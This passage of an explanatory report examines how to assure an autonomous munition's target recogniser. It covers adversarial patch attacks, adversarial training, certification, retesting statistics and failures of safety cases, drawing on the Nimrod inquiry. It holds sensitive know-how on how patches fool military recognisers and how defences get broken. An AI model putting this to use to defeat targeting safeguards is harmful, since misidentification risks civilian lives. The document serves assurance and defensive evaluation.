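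3. For 620 of 1,000 test images of civilian vehicles, no single square patch covering up to 2% of the image can cause a strike. Testers found working patches for 140 of the others and can't rule them out for the remaining 240. An enemy who chooses the view may succeed nearly every time.
4. The programme has no evidence about larger patches, two patches on one vehicle, lamps aimed at the camera, tampered training data, or civilian vans with welded plates.
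5. The risk of a mistaken strike is High in natural conditions and High under attack. The user representative concurs.
6. The acceptance lapses if anyone changes the parameters, if intelligence reports a sheet longer than 3.9 metres or a second sheet on the same vehicle, or if an investigator can't explain a mistaken strike by either claim.

A programme would most like to delete the fourth paragraph, because it shows how much the official is accepting without evidence. It is also the only part of the statement where a commander can learn what the tests left out.

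A condition such as "do not use where patches have appeared" is a procedure, and MIL-STD-882E ranks procedures and training last among ways to reduce risk, below design changes, engineered features and warning devices. The standard advises against relying on them alone for Catastrophic hazards. The condition would also fail on the first day the enemy used a patch, because none would have appeared there before.

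### Rules under revision

DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. If the group recommended a revision and the Pentagon's standardisation council approved, the Air Force would prepare MIL-STD-882F in increments and then plan 882G. Mutuel's briefing lists AI and civilian harm among the subjects for 882F. The group had earlier looked for a non-government standard to use instead and rejected the only serious candidate. According to Hales, one reason was that it didn't require approval before exposing people to known hazards.

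The June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, set an early September deadline for updating the autonomy directive. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported that the update was to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities. No revised directive seems to have become public by early December. The memorandum also requires agencies to test AI systems for security and reliability, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. Those are roughly the subjects of the adversarial and statistical claims, but Mondaq describes no rule for combining the claims or accepting the remaining risk. A programme that starts now should plan around the 2023 directive and expect to redo some of the work.

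The department is reorganising how it buys autonomous weapons. On September 30, 2026, it created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 1, 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes plans for an acquisition process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The Army is also creating a portfolio executive for autonomy with centralised acquisition authority. If that executive takes over the duties of program executive officers, one person could accept the Serious risks of many autonomous weapons, while the Army's acquisition executive would still have to accept the High ones.

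The new command's authority is unsettled. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that project leaders are to discuss its acquisition powers with Congress by December 31, 2026, and that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if no legislation follows. Under a Senate bill, a similar command would have authority over operational testing. The organisation that wants the weapons in service would then also judge whether they work, so somebody outside it should probably accept the residual risk.

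The counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 shows how faster approval could affect adversarial evidence. According to ExecutiveGov, a service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. A new enemy pattern doesn't change the system, so an official could read the rule as barring a second review just when the adversary claim has failed. The memorandum also directs approvers to issue interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, which 3,000 random trials without a failure could appear to do. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department issued a corrected copy in November, so some details may differ. The memorandum doesn't apply to the munition, but a programme under similar pressure could adopt the same practices.

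Project Agincourt's leaders wrote in an October 19 letter that the department would decide which systems to expand based on competitions, exercises and combat performance, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat supplies real scenes and a real enemy, which no test range can match. But the enemy will have recovered few copies of a munition during its first months in combat, so early results may be a poor guide to later attacks. If the department expands production based on those results, the acquisition executive would be accepting the adversarial risk for a much larger stock just as the enemy learns how to exploit the munition's weaknesses.

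## Hardening against attack and retesting for reliability

The testers found working patches for 140 of the munition's test images, and the supplier will want to fix this weakness. The usual remedy is hardening, which means changing a model, normally by retraining, so that attacks succeed less often. But retraining produces new parameters, and the 3,000 clean trials are evidence about the old ones. Retraining can also make a recogniser worse at telling lorries from tanks when nobody is attacking.

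### How adversarial training works

In ordinary training, a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that rises as the outputs get more wrong. Adversarial training, the most common way to harden a model, adds an attack to each round:

1. The program takes a batch of labelled pictures and makes a tiny random change to each.
2. For every colour value, it calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would raise the loss, and moves the value that way.
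3. If a value has now moved further than the attack bound allows, the program cuts the change back to the bound.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, often ten times, to get close to the most damaging picture within the bound.
5. It adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, using the original labels, and takes the next batch.

Each round needs new attacks because the parameters keep changing. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a round with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. For the munition, the program would alter only the pixels inside a patch and would also have to choose where to put the patch. Because the attack is a search, hardening the recogniser does not produce certificates, which have to be computed separately.

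### Why hardening can cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each object belongs to one of two classes and has one strong feature, which indicates the right class 95% of the time, and many weak features that each barely favour the right class.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the right class and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature gives the right class only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 largely cancels the noise, so the average is right 99.9% of the time, and a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on it. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 changes each mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses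 only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, because that feature is either 1 or −1 and a shift of 0.06 can't reverse it.

Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help much. The strong feature misleads in 5% of cases, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong in at most a fifth of them. It must get the rest right by following the weak features. The attacker can reverse the weak features wherever the strong one is right, so that those cases look to the classifier like the ones where the strong feature misleads. Its accuracy under this attack is at most 19%, and more training data would not change that limit.

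Hardening may reduce accuracy less for real vehicles than in this example, since people can recognise a lorry with a printed sheet on it. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training sometimes raised ordinary accuracy when training pictures were scarce, most clearly for handwritten digits, but lowered it when there were more pictures. A programme with few pictures of a foreign tank might therefore gain from hardening, but it would have to test the new recogniser to find out.

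Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into a setting that developers can adjust. They split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attack within the bound could push over to another label. Their method, TRADES, trains the classifier f to minimise the average of

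L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max L(f(x), f(x′))

where L is the loss, x a picture, y its correct label and x′ any altered version within the bound. The first term penalises wrong labels on ordinary pictures, and the second penalises outputs that change under attack. Raising 1/λ gives more weight to the second.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and cut ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, the same change lowered ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

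A developer who tracks only the robust error could miss an increase in the munition's natural error. If hardening cuts the boundary error from 14% to 5% but triples the natural error from 0.1% to 0.3%, the robust error still falls from 14.1% to 5.3%.

### Accuracy on current benchmarks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks hardened image classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks. The table gives its CIFAR results as of April 2026 and the ImageNet result that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists for the most robust model. The bound is the largest change an attack may make to any colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

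| Test pictures and bound | Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Top-ranked model | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Mixture of an ordinary and a hardened model | 95.2% | 68.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | Top-ranked model | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, 4 | Most robust model | 78.8% | 62.1% |

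The ImageNet figure under attack may be slightly too high. A different attack lowered the CIFAR-10 result of a model hardened by the same method from 75.3% to 73.1%.

The trade-off has shrunk since 2018. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the top CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic images and found that larger models and more realistic synthetic images both help. Mixing an ordinary classifier with a hardened one keeps ordinary accuracy high but requires running two networks. Bunzel found that the average ordinary accuracy of hardened models on ImageNet rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

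Hardening still reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, though. Bunzel compared 30 hardened ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design and found that the hardened models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, but *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a modest loss from a newer method too. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, no matter how much computing power developers use. People in their small study reached about the same accuracy, because some attacked images no longer showed the original object.

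These benchmarks are a poor guide to the munition. They test small changes to every pixel rather than patches, and a munition's processor may be too small to run the larger models. They are also too small to reliably detect the differences that matter here. A rise of 0.2 percentage points in the error rate is 20 more errors on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size when a model gets 600 wrong.

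### Three ways to retest

Suppose hardening has raised the recogniser's true error rate on civilian vehicles to 0.3%. If the testers repeated the 3,000-trial test, they would expect about nine errors, and the recogniser would have only about a 0.01% chance of passing. A programme that reused the old result would still claim a rate below 0.1%. For a munition that meets ten civilian vehicles in its life, the true chance of a mistaken strike would be about 3%, but the figure recorded in the file would be below 1%.

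The safest course is to repeat the whole test with freshly drawn encounters. This requires no assumptions about how the new recogniser resembles the old one, though it still needs a correct profile and independent trials. It is expensive, and it doesn't fully protect a buyer who lets the supplier keep submitting new versions. If ten successive versions all have an error rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

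A Bayesian retest gives the old trials some weight. If the testers count each old trial as half a new one, the 3,000 old trials are worth 1,500 new ones, and the testers need only about 1,500 new trials without an error.

| Method | Fresh trials | Passes if the true rate is 0.1% | Passes if the true rate is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the old result forward | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Count old trials at half weight | 1,500 | 22% | 1.1% |
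| Repeat the full test | 3,000 | 5% | 0.01% |

The half weight rests on a judgement that the two recognisers fail at similar rates. A programme with a long record of measured updates could base the weight on how much earlier updates changed the error rate. Without such a record, similarity is a poor assumption after hardening, because hardening is meant to change how the recogniser responds to pictures.

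In a paired comparison, the testers run both recognisers on the same fresh encounters. Suppose they use recordings of 10,000 civilian vehicles:

| | New recogniser right | New recogniser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old recogniser right | 9,968 | 28 |
| Old recogniser wrong | 2 | 2 |

The old recogniser made four errors (0.04%) and the new one made 30 (0.3%). Only the encounters where exactly one of them was wrong show which is more reliable. There were 30 of these, and the new recogniser was wrong in 28 of them. If the two were equally reliable, each would be equally likely to be the one that was wrong, and the chance of the new one being wrong in 28 or more would be about 1 in 2 million. Hardening has therefore almost certainly made the recogniser less reliable. The testers can also look at the 28 pictures to see what went wrong.

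Pairing tests both recognisers on the same sample, so neither gets an easier one by luck. But a comparison that finds no significant difference is easy to misread. If 3,000 fresh encounters produce no case in which only the new recogniser is wrong, the rate of such cases is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Bounding the new recogniser's total error rate requires adding the old recogniser's limit of 0.1%, which gives 0.2% at 90% confidence. Counting the new recogniser's errors directly could support a stricter claim from the same recordings.

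The comparison also needs fresh encounters for both recognisers. The old one made no errors on the 3,000 encounters in its acceptance test, perhaps partly by luck, so a new recogniser with the same true error rate could only tie or look worse on them.

### How a reused test set misleads

Even if developers never see the test pictures, information about them can still reach the model through the test results. Suppose the new recogniser's 0.3% error rate comes from 300 rare kinds of scene, such as a white van with a ladder on its roof, each making up 0.001% of encounters. The test produces nine errors, probably from nine different kinds of scene. The testers describe the errors to the supplier, who collects similar pictures and retrains the recogniser until it handles all nine.

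The true error rate has fallen from 0.3% to 0.291%. If the testers run the same 3,000 encounters again, the recogniser makes no errors, even though no test picture entered the training data, and the testers report a rate below 0.1%.

Reporting only a pass or a fail reveals less about the test encounters, but a supplier who submits many versions and keeps the one that passes is still selecting for performance on those 3,000 encounters. Testers should draw new encounters for each formal test and limit the number of submissions. They can give the used pictures to the developers, since these will be more useful as training data.

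The Department of Defense expects the independent test dataset to grow over time, but this helps only if testers base the reliability claim on the new data. If they add 1,000 new pictures to 3,000 that have already influenced the model, the average score over all 4,000 will still overstate the model's reliability.

A recogniser hardened on the 140 known patches will probably resist those patches, but it may fail against others that an enemy designs for its new parameters. The red team therefore also has to attack the new recogniser from the beginning.

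### Updates that void the certificates

An update unrelated to attacks can also damage the adversary claim. Suppose the munition performs poorly on snow-covered vans, and the supplier retrains its recogniser on winter pictures. Fresh trials show that the natural error rate has halved. But the 620 certificates no longer apply, because they cover only the old parameters. The new recogniser might receive 550 certificates or 680.

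Certified accuracy stays at 62% if 80 pictures lose their certificates and 80 others gain one, but an enemy may then have new views to exploit.

Programmes have little excuse for not renewing the certificates. Certifying each picture takes 666 runs of the classifier, so 1,000 pictures take under two hours at 100 runs a second. The red team's search of the uncertified pictures takes much longer, so a hurried programme is more likely to skip it.

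### What triggers new tests in US rules

Under Department of Defense rules, programme managers' triggers for new tests after fielding must cover both operational and live-fire testing. A monitoring plan must identify changes to the design or environment that may require more tests. If developers keep training a model, the test plan must also state which tests will follow and how changes in performance relate to earlier results. Under the rules, new sensors, new data and a changing threat are also reasons to measure performance again.

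These requirements cover both directions of the problem, but they set no numerical trigger and don't specify when a retrained model needs a full new reliability test. They call for regression tests, which rerun earlier tests to check that an update has broken nothing. These tests are good at catching damage but give weak support to a reliability claim, because they usually reuse the same cases. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists rapid configuration changes as one reason test results are hard to generalise.

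For the munition, a sensible trigger for retesting would be any change to the parameters or to the threshold for calling something a target. This would include routine updates, because retraining on new data without thorough tests can change a system's behaviour in unintended ways (*Implementing Responsible AI*, 2023). The supplier could save money by combining several small changes into one release, so that the testers only have to retest once.

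An urgent update is harder because units may want a hardened recogniser within days if the enemy starts using a pattern that fools the current one. The department wants fielded systems to be able to return to an earlier version when problems appear, but here the earlier version is the one the enemy can fool. The testers could run about 1,000 fresh trials first. If the recogniser makes no errors, the trials support an upper limit of 0.3% on its error rate at 95% confidence. The official can then decide whether protection against the new pattern justifies accepting a limit three times as high until the full test is finished.

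## How two-part arguments fail

The munition's assurance case could mislead the official who relies on it even if every trial and certificate in it is correct. Most of the ways this can happen have to be illustrated with invented examples, but a public inquiry documented a military safety case that failed in several of these ways at once.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The Nimrod already had a safety case, an assurance case about safety. The safety case took the aircraft's manufacturer nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

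The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, describes the errors in the Nimrod safety case. The safety case wrongly credited the compartment where the fire started with a fire detection and suppression system. It also listed a hot-air duct there as in use only during engine start, when crews used it throughout the flight. It put the likelihood of a fuel-coupling leak at once in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the fleet had about one a fortnight. About 40% of the hazards were still open, and *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) says these included the fatal one.

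Everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so the writers of the safety case were documenting something they already believed. The fleet had lost aircraft before, including one that its crew ditched after a fire they couldn't put out. None of the aircrew or engineers at the Nimrod's home base helped to write the case, and very few knew it existed.

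The munition's supplier could make the same mistake after 3,000 clean trials, by treating everything else in the case as paperwork. A reviewer should be suspicious if, while the case was being written, no hazard turned out worse than expected and no test led to a redesign. The reviewer can also pick a few claimed safeguards and ask to see them work. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and having the armed forces write them, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

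That last lesson carries over well. Someone who has flown the munition would know whether it often circles back for a second look, just as any Nimrod engineer could have explained when the duct was hot. But an inspector could look inside the Nimrod's compartment and see that it had no fire suppression, while nobody can see a weakness by looking at a recogniser's parameters. The Nimrod safety case also made no use of decades of maintenance records, which a new munition doesn't have. And leaking fuel doesn't adapt to engineers' fixes, so we can't learn from the Nimrod how to deal with an enemy who does.

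### Conditions that neither leg tests

Both test teams can do what their plans require and still leave a case uncovered. Suppose a civilian lorry is hauling a wrecked tank to a scrapyard. The random trials miss it because they draw on peacetime traffic footage, which contains no such load. The certificates don't cover it either, because they apply to printed patches.

The claim that the two legs leave nothing out needs its own evidence. For an argument divided by hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, suggest a diligent hazard analysis using a well-accepted method, but they also let writers state the claim as an assumption. For the munition, it will probably have to stay an assumption, since no method of analysis can list everything an enemy might think of.

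A reviewer can easily find one gap by comparing the lists of exclusions that the two test plans should contain. If a condition such as smoke is on both lists, neither test provides evidence about it, and the programme has to test it, restrict the munition's use or report it to the official as an open risk. The wrecked tank would be on neither list because nobody thought of it, so the reviewer also needs to ask people who know the roads and the war.

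### One image collection behind both legs

The two parts of an argument can look independent but depend on the same source of images. Suppose the 3,000 trials and the 1,000 certified images all came from one sensor simulation, which draws vehicles with sharper edges than the munition's real camera records. On real images, the recogniser's natural error rate is 0.3% instead of less than 0.1%, and its certified accuracy is 45% instead of 62%. The simulation made both results too favourable, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

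A reviewer can look for shared assumptions by tracing the statistical and adversarial results back to their images, labels and simulation software. If both results depend on the same source, the case has a shared assumption that its writers should state. Littlewood and Wright varied whether a wrong specification also meant a wrong test oracle, and showed how much such a shared fault can matter.

The repair is to repeat some of the tests in each part of the argument on pictures from another source. A change is easier to detect in the certificates than in the natural error rate. If the testers photograph 100 real lorries from the air, they should get between about 52 and 72 certificates if the true share is still 62%. A true share of 45% would usually give a count below that range. If the natural error rate is 0.3%, the same 100 pictures have only a 26% chance of including even one error. A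 drop in certified accuracy on a small set of real pictures is therefore a warning that the random trials were unrealistic too.

### Failed searches that readers take for proof

A red team reports that it found no working patch for 240 of the uncertified images. Two documents later, the summary describes those images as "robust". Nobody has lied, but the summary makes a claim about the recogniser that the search doesn't support, because the red team may have missed a working patch.

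Research on defences against adversarial inputs shows how unreliable that step is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker who knows the whole model, and none had a certificate. Seven hid the information that common attacks use to make progress, so the attacks stalled although the weakness was still there. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits set in the defences' own papers. Adversarial training held up better. Attacks on it sometimes succeeded, but not often enough to contradict the claims made for it.

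Testing then improved. Almost no authors tried attacks designed for their own defence in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although almost all had gone through such tests. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. The tools for testing them properly already existed, and the researchers blamed how authors had used them. For example, authors often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

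The thirteen defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that all of them failed doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. Even if they had been a random sample, up to 21% of all defences could be sound at 95% confidence. The counts are also old and don't establish how defences published in 2025 or 2026 would fare. The results for hardened image classifiers are more encouraging, since a different attack took only about two percentage points off one recent model's score. But that result covers a single training method on a standard benchmark, and far fewer outsiders would check the work of a weapon's developers.

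Some results suggest that a search was weak. According to Athalye and colleagues, testers should worry if attackers who know less about the model do better than those who know more, or if random changes succeed where a directed search has failed. Allowing larger alterations should also raise the success rate, up to 100% when there is no limit. The munition's testers could let the patch cover the whole image, so that the attacker can replace the lorry with a picture of a tank. If the search still fails on some images, the search is at fault.

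Passing these checks doesn't prove that a search was good. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that researchers had started to treat the checklist as a sufficient test, although some flawed defences pass it.

A second team helps more. Suppose it attacks the same 380 images without seeing the first team's results and finds patches for 150, including 105 (75%) of the first team's 140. If it also found 75% of all the weak images, there are about 200, and the two teams have found 185 of them. The true total is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to miss the same things. The report should give this estimate along with the hours each team spent, the access it had and the approaches that failed, and it should describe the remaining images as "not broken" rather than "robust".

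### Bounds chosen because they can be proved

Masking proofs work well against a single small square patch, which gives a test team a reason to assume that the enemy will print only one such patch. The team may make this assumption without noticing if it took the patch size from the research papers along with the method.

A supplier can also shrink the bound after a bad result. Suppose the recogniser's certified accuracy is 25% for patches covering 4% of the image and 62% for patches covering 2%. Both figures are true, but a report that gives only the second looks much better. The Military Aviation Authority warns of what the safety researcher Tim Kelly called "apologetic" safety cases, which teams write after they have settled the design, when changing it is no longer practical. A bound that shrinks late in the programme is probably a sign of such a case.

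Athalye and colleagues remark that attackers can often succeed easily by going beyond the alterations that a defence assumes. This also applies to certified defences, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites an attack designed to break them. Such an attack must either exceed the certified bound or exploit a fault in how the defence was built.

A reviewer can check for this failure by comparing the date the bound was set with the date of the first certification run. Someone outside the test team should set the bound, in metres, before that run. The testers should then report certified accuracy at several patch sizes, including the size at which it falls to zero.

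### A strong leg that lends credit to a weak one

Multiplying doubts that belong to separate claims can make the adversary leg look stronger than its evidence justifies. Cutting the search for attacks short can do the same, and is harder to notice. Suppose the programme had planned twelve weeks of red-team attacks, and the results of the 3,000 clean trials arrive first. The manager now thinks the recogniser is reliable and cuts the attacks to two weeks. The team finds 60 working patches instead of the 140 it would have found in twelve weeks, so the adversary leg looks stronger because the reliability leg did well.

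Strong evidence for one part of the argument can make people less careful about the other. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying had this effect on the people who were supposed to examine its hazards. A mathematical proof can also impress officials so much that nobody asks where the operational profile used in the statistical tests came from.

To check whether the weaker leg is being accepted only because the other is strong, a reviewer can remove the stronger leg from the file and ask whether the weaker one would still be acceptable. Warning signs include phrases such as "given the excellent trial results" in the section on patches, and a budget that changed after the first results. Programmes can prevent most of this by fixing the effort for both legs in advance and having separate reviewers record their verdicts before seeing each other's.

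### Components that behave differently once assembled

The Nimrod fire probably started without a broken part, because a valve was in front of a hot duct. According to the Military Aviation Authority, fuel most likely overflowed through the valve during air-to-air refuelling, and both the valve and the duct were working as designed.

The munition could have a similar problem. Suppose the testers certified the recogniser on whole images, but the finished munition has a tracking program that cuts out each vehicle and enlarges it before passing it to the recogniser. At 60 metres, a printed sheet 2 metres square fills 0.5% of the whole image, well within the 2% bound. In a cut-out cropped to a roof 2.5 metres wide and 12 metres long, the same sheet fills 13%. All 620 certificates are still valid, but they don't cover any of the images the recogniser receives in the finished munition.

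Integration can also help, for example if the tracking program requires the same label in several frames before the munition may strike. The National Academies note that the details of integration can expand or limit the openings for an attack, and that even an update to a sensor's software can change the data a model receives.

A warning sign is a test report that identifies the recogniser but not the camera, the tracking program or their versions. Testers can fix the problem by recording exactly what the recogniser receives during flights of the complete munition, then repeating the trials and certificates on those recordings. The top claim should also concern the decision to strike, because the recogniser's label is only one step towards that decision.

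### Claims that expire when the enemy adapts

The National Academies expect attacks on AI to evolve quickly at first, as attacks on computer networks did in the early 2000s, and more comprehensive defences to follow. An assurance case that was sound at approval can therefore become misleading even if the munition does not change.

The claim based on certificates should expire when a specific event occurs, such as a report of a sheet that exceeds the bound. The claim based on the red team's search should expire on a set date, because attack methods improve even if the enemy does nothing visible. That date should perhaps be no later than the next revision of the threat report, which also goes out of date.

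This failure is visible in the approval document if it has no expiry date and names nobody with the authority to withdraw a claim. Notice of a withdrawal also has to reach the people who launch the munition. If it takes three weeks to reach them and they launch 40 munitions a week, they will launch 120 under a claim that no longer holds. The Nimrod's safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer's site, so a correction would have reached hardly anyone. A programme could instead put the expiry conditions in the software that units use to plan missions.

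### Whether the argument gives false comfort

Because the two-part case can fail in so many ways, a critic could argue that it does more harm than good. Haddon-Cave said that safety cases can become a "comfort blanket", and that some had lulled people into a false sense of security. On this view, the official should set aside the legs and their percentages and ask one experienced sceptic to study the munition and decide whether to trust it. The sceptic could weigh things the case's structure leaves out, and a supplier could not satisfy the sceptic by narrowing a bound.

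Bloomfield and Rushby think justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for a learned recogniser, so they deal with AI separately. How well safety cases in general meet their purpose is also a question that still needs evidence, according to *Safety Cases*, a review of research on the method.

However, people can check an explicit claim and withdraw it. "Safe anyway" was itself an overall judgement by experienced people, and it was wrong. The claim that a compartment had fire suppression was also wrong, but anyone could have disproved it by inspecting the compartment. Researchers could likewise show exactly where the broken defences failed, because the developers had stated what kind of attacker they meant to resist and, for all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, had published their code or supplied it on request. A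 sceptic who says only "I am satisfied" gives nobody a reason to reconsider that judgement when the enemy starts printing larger sheets.

However, the false claims in the Nimrod safety case were explicit for more than a year before the fire, and nobody corrected them. Explicit claims help only if someone with access, skill and no stake in the answer checks them. Kelly observed that the ability to challenge a safety case gets much less attention than the ability to write one. Secrecy makes the problem worse for weapons, because few outsiders will get a copy of the recogniser to attack.

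The sceptic's best role is to review the two-part case, with the authority to reject it. Haddon-Cave similarly called safety cases invaluable and recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them in a shorter form. If a programme can't provide such a reviewer, a page listing what nobody knows about the munition would serve the official better than a full case, as the sceptic argues.

| Failure | Sign | Repair |
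|---|---|---|
| Writers confirm what they already believe | Writing the case changed nothing | Involve operators; inspect claimed safeguards |
| Neither leg tests a condition | It is on both lists of exclusions, or on no list | Test it, restrict use or report it as open |
| Both legs share an assumption | Results trace back to the same images or simulation | Repeat part of each leg on real pictures |
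| Readers take a failed search for proof | "Robust" appears without hours, access or failed approaches | Use a second team; write "not broken" |
| Testers choose a bound they can prove | The bound is in pixels, or is later than the first results | Have an outsider set it first, in metres |
| A strong leg lends credit to a weak one | Effort on one leg fell after good results in the other | Fix effort in advance; review separately |
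| Results don't survive integration | The report omits the camera and tracking program | Retest on inputs recorded in flight |
| The enemy adapts | No expiry date, and nobody named to withdraw the claim | Set dates and triggers; notify units |
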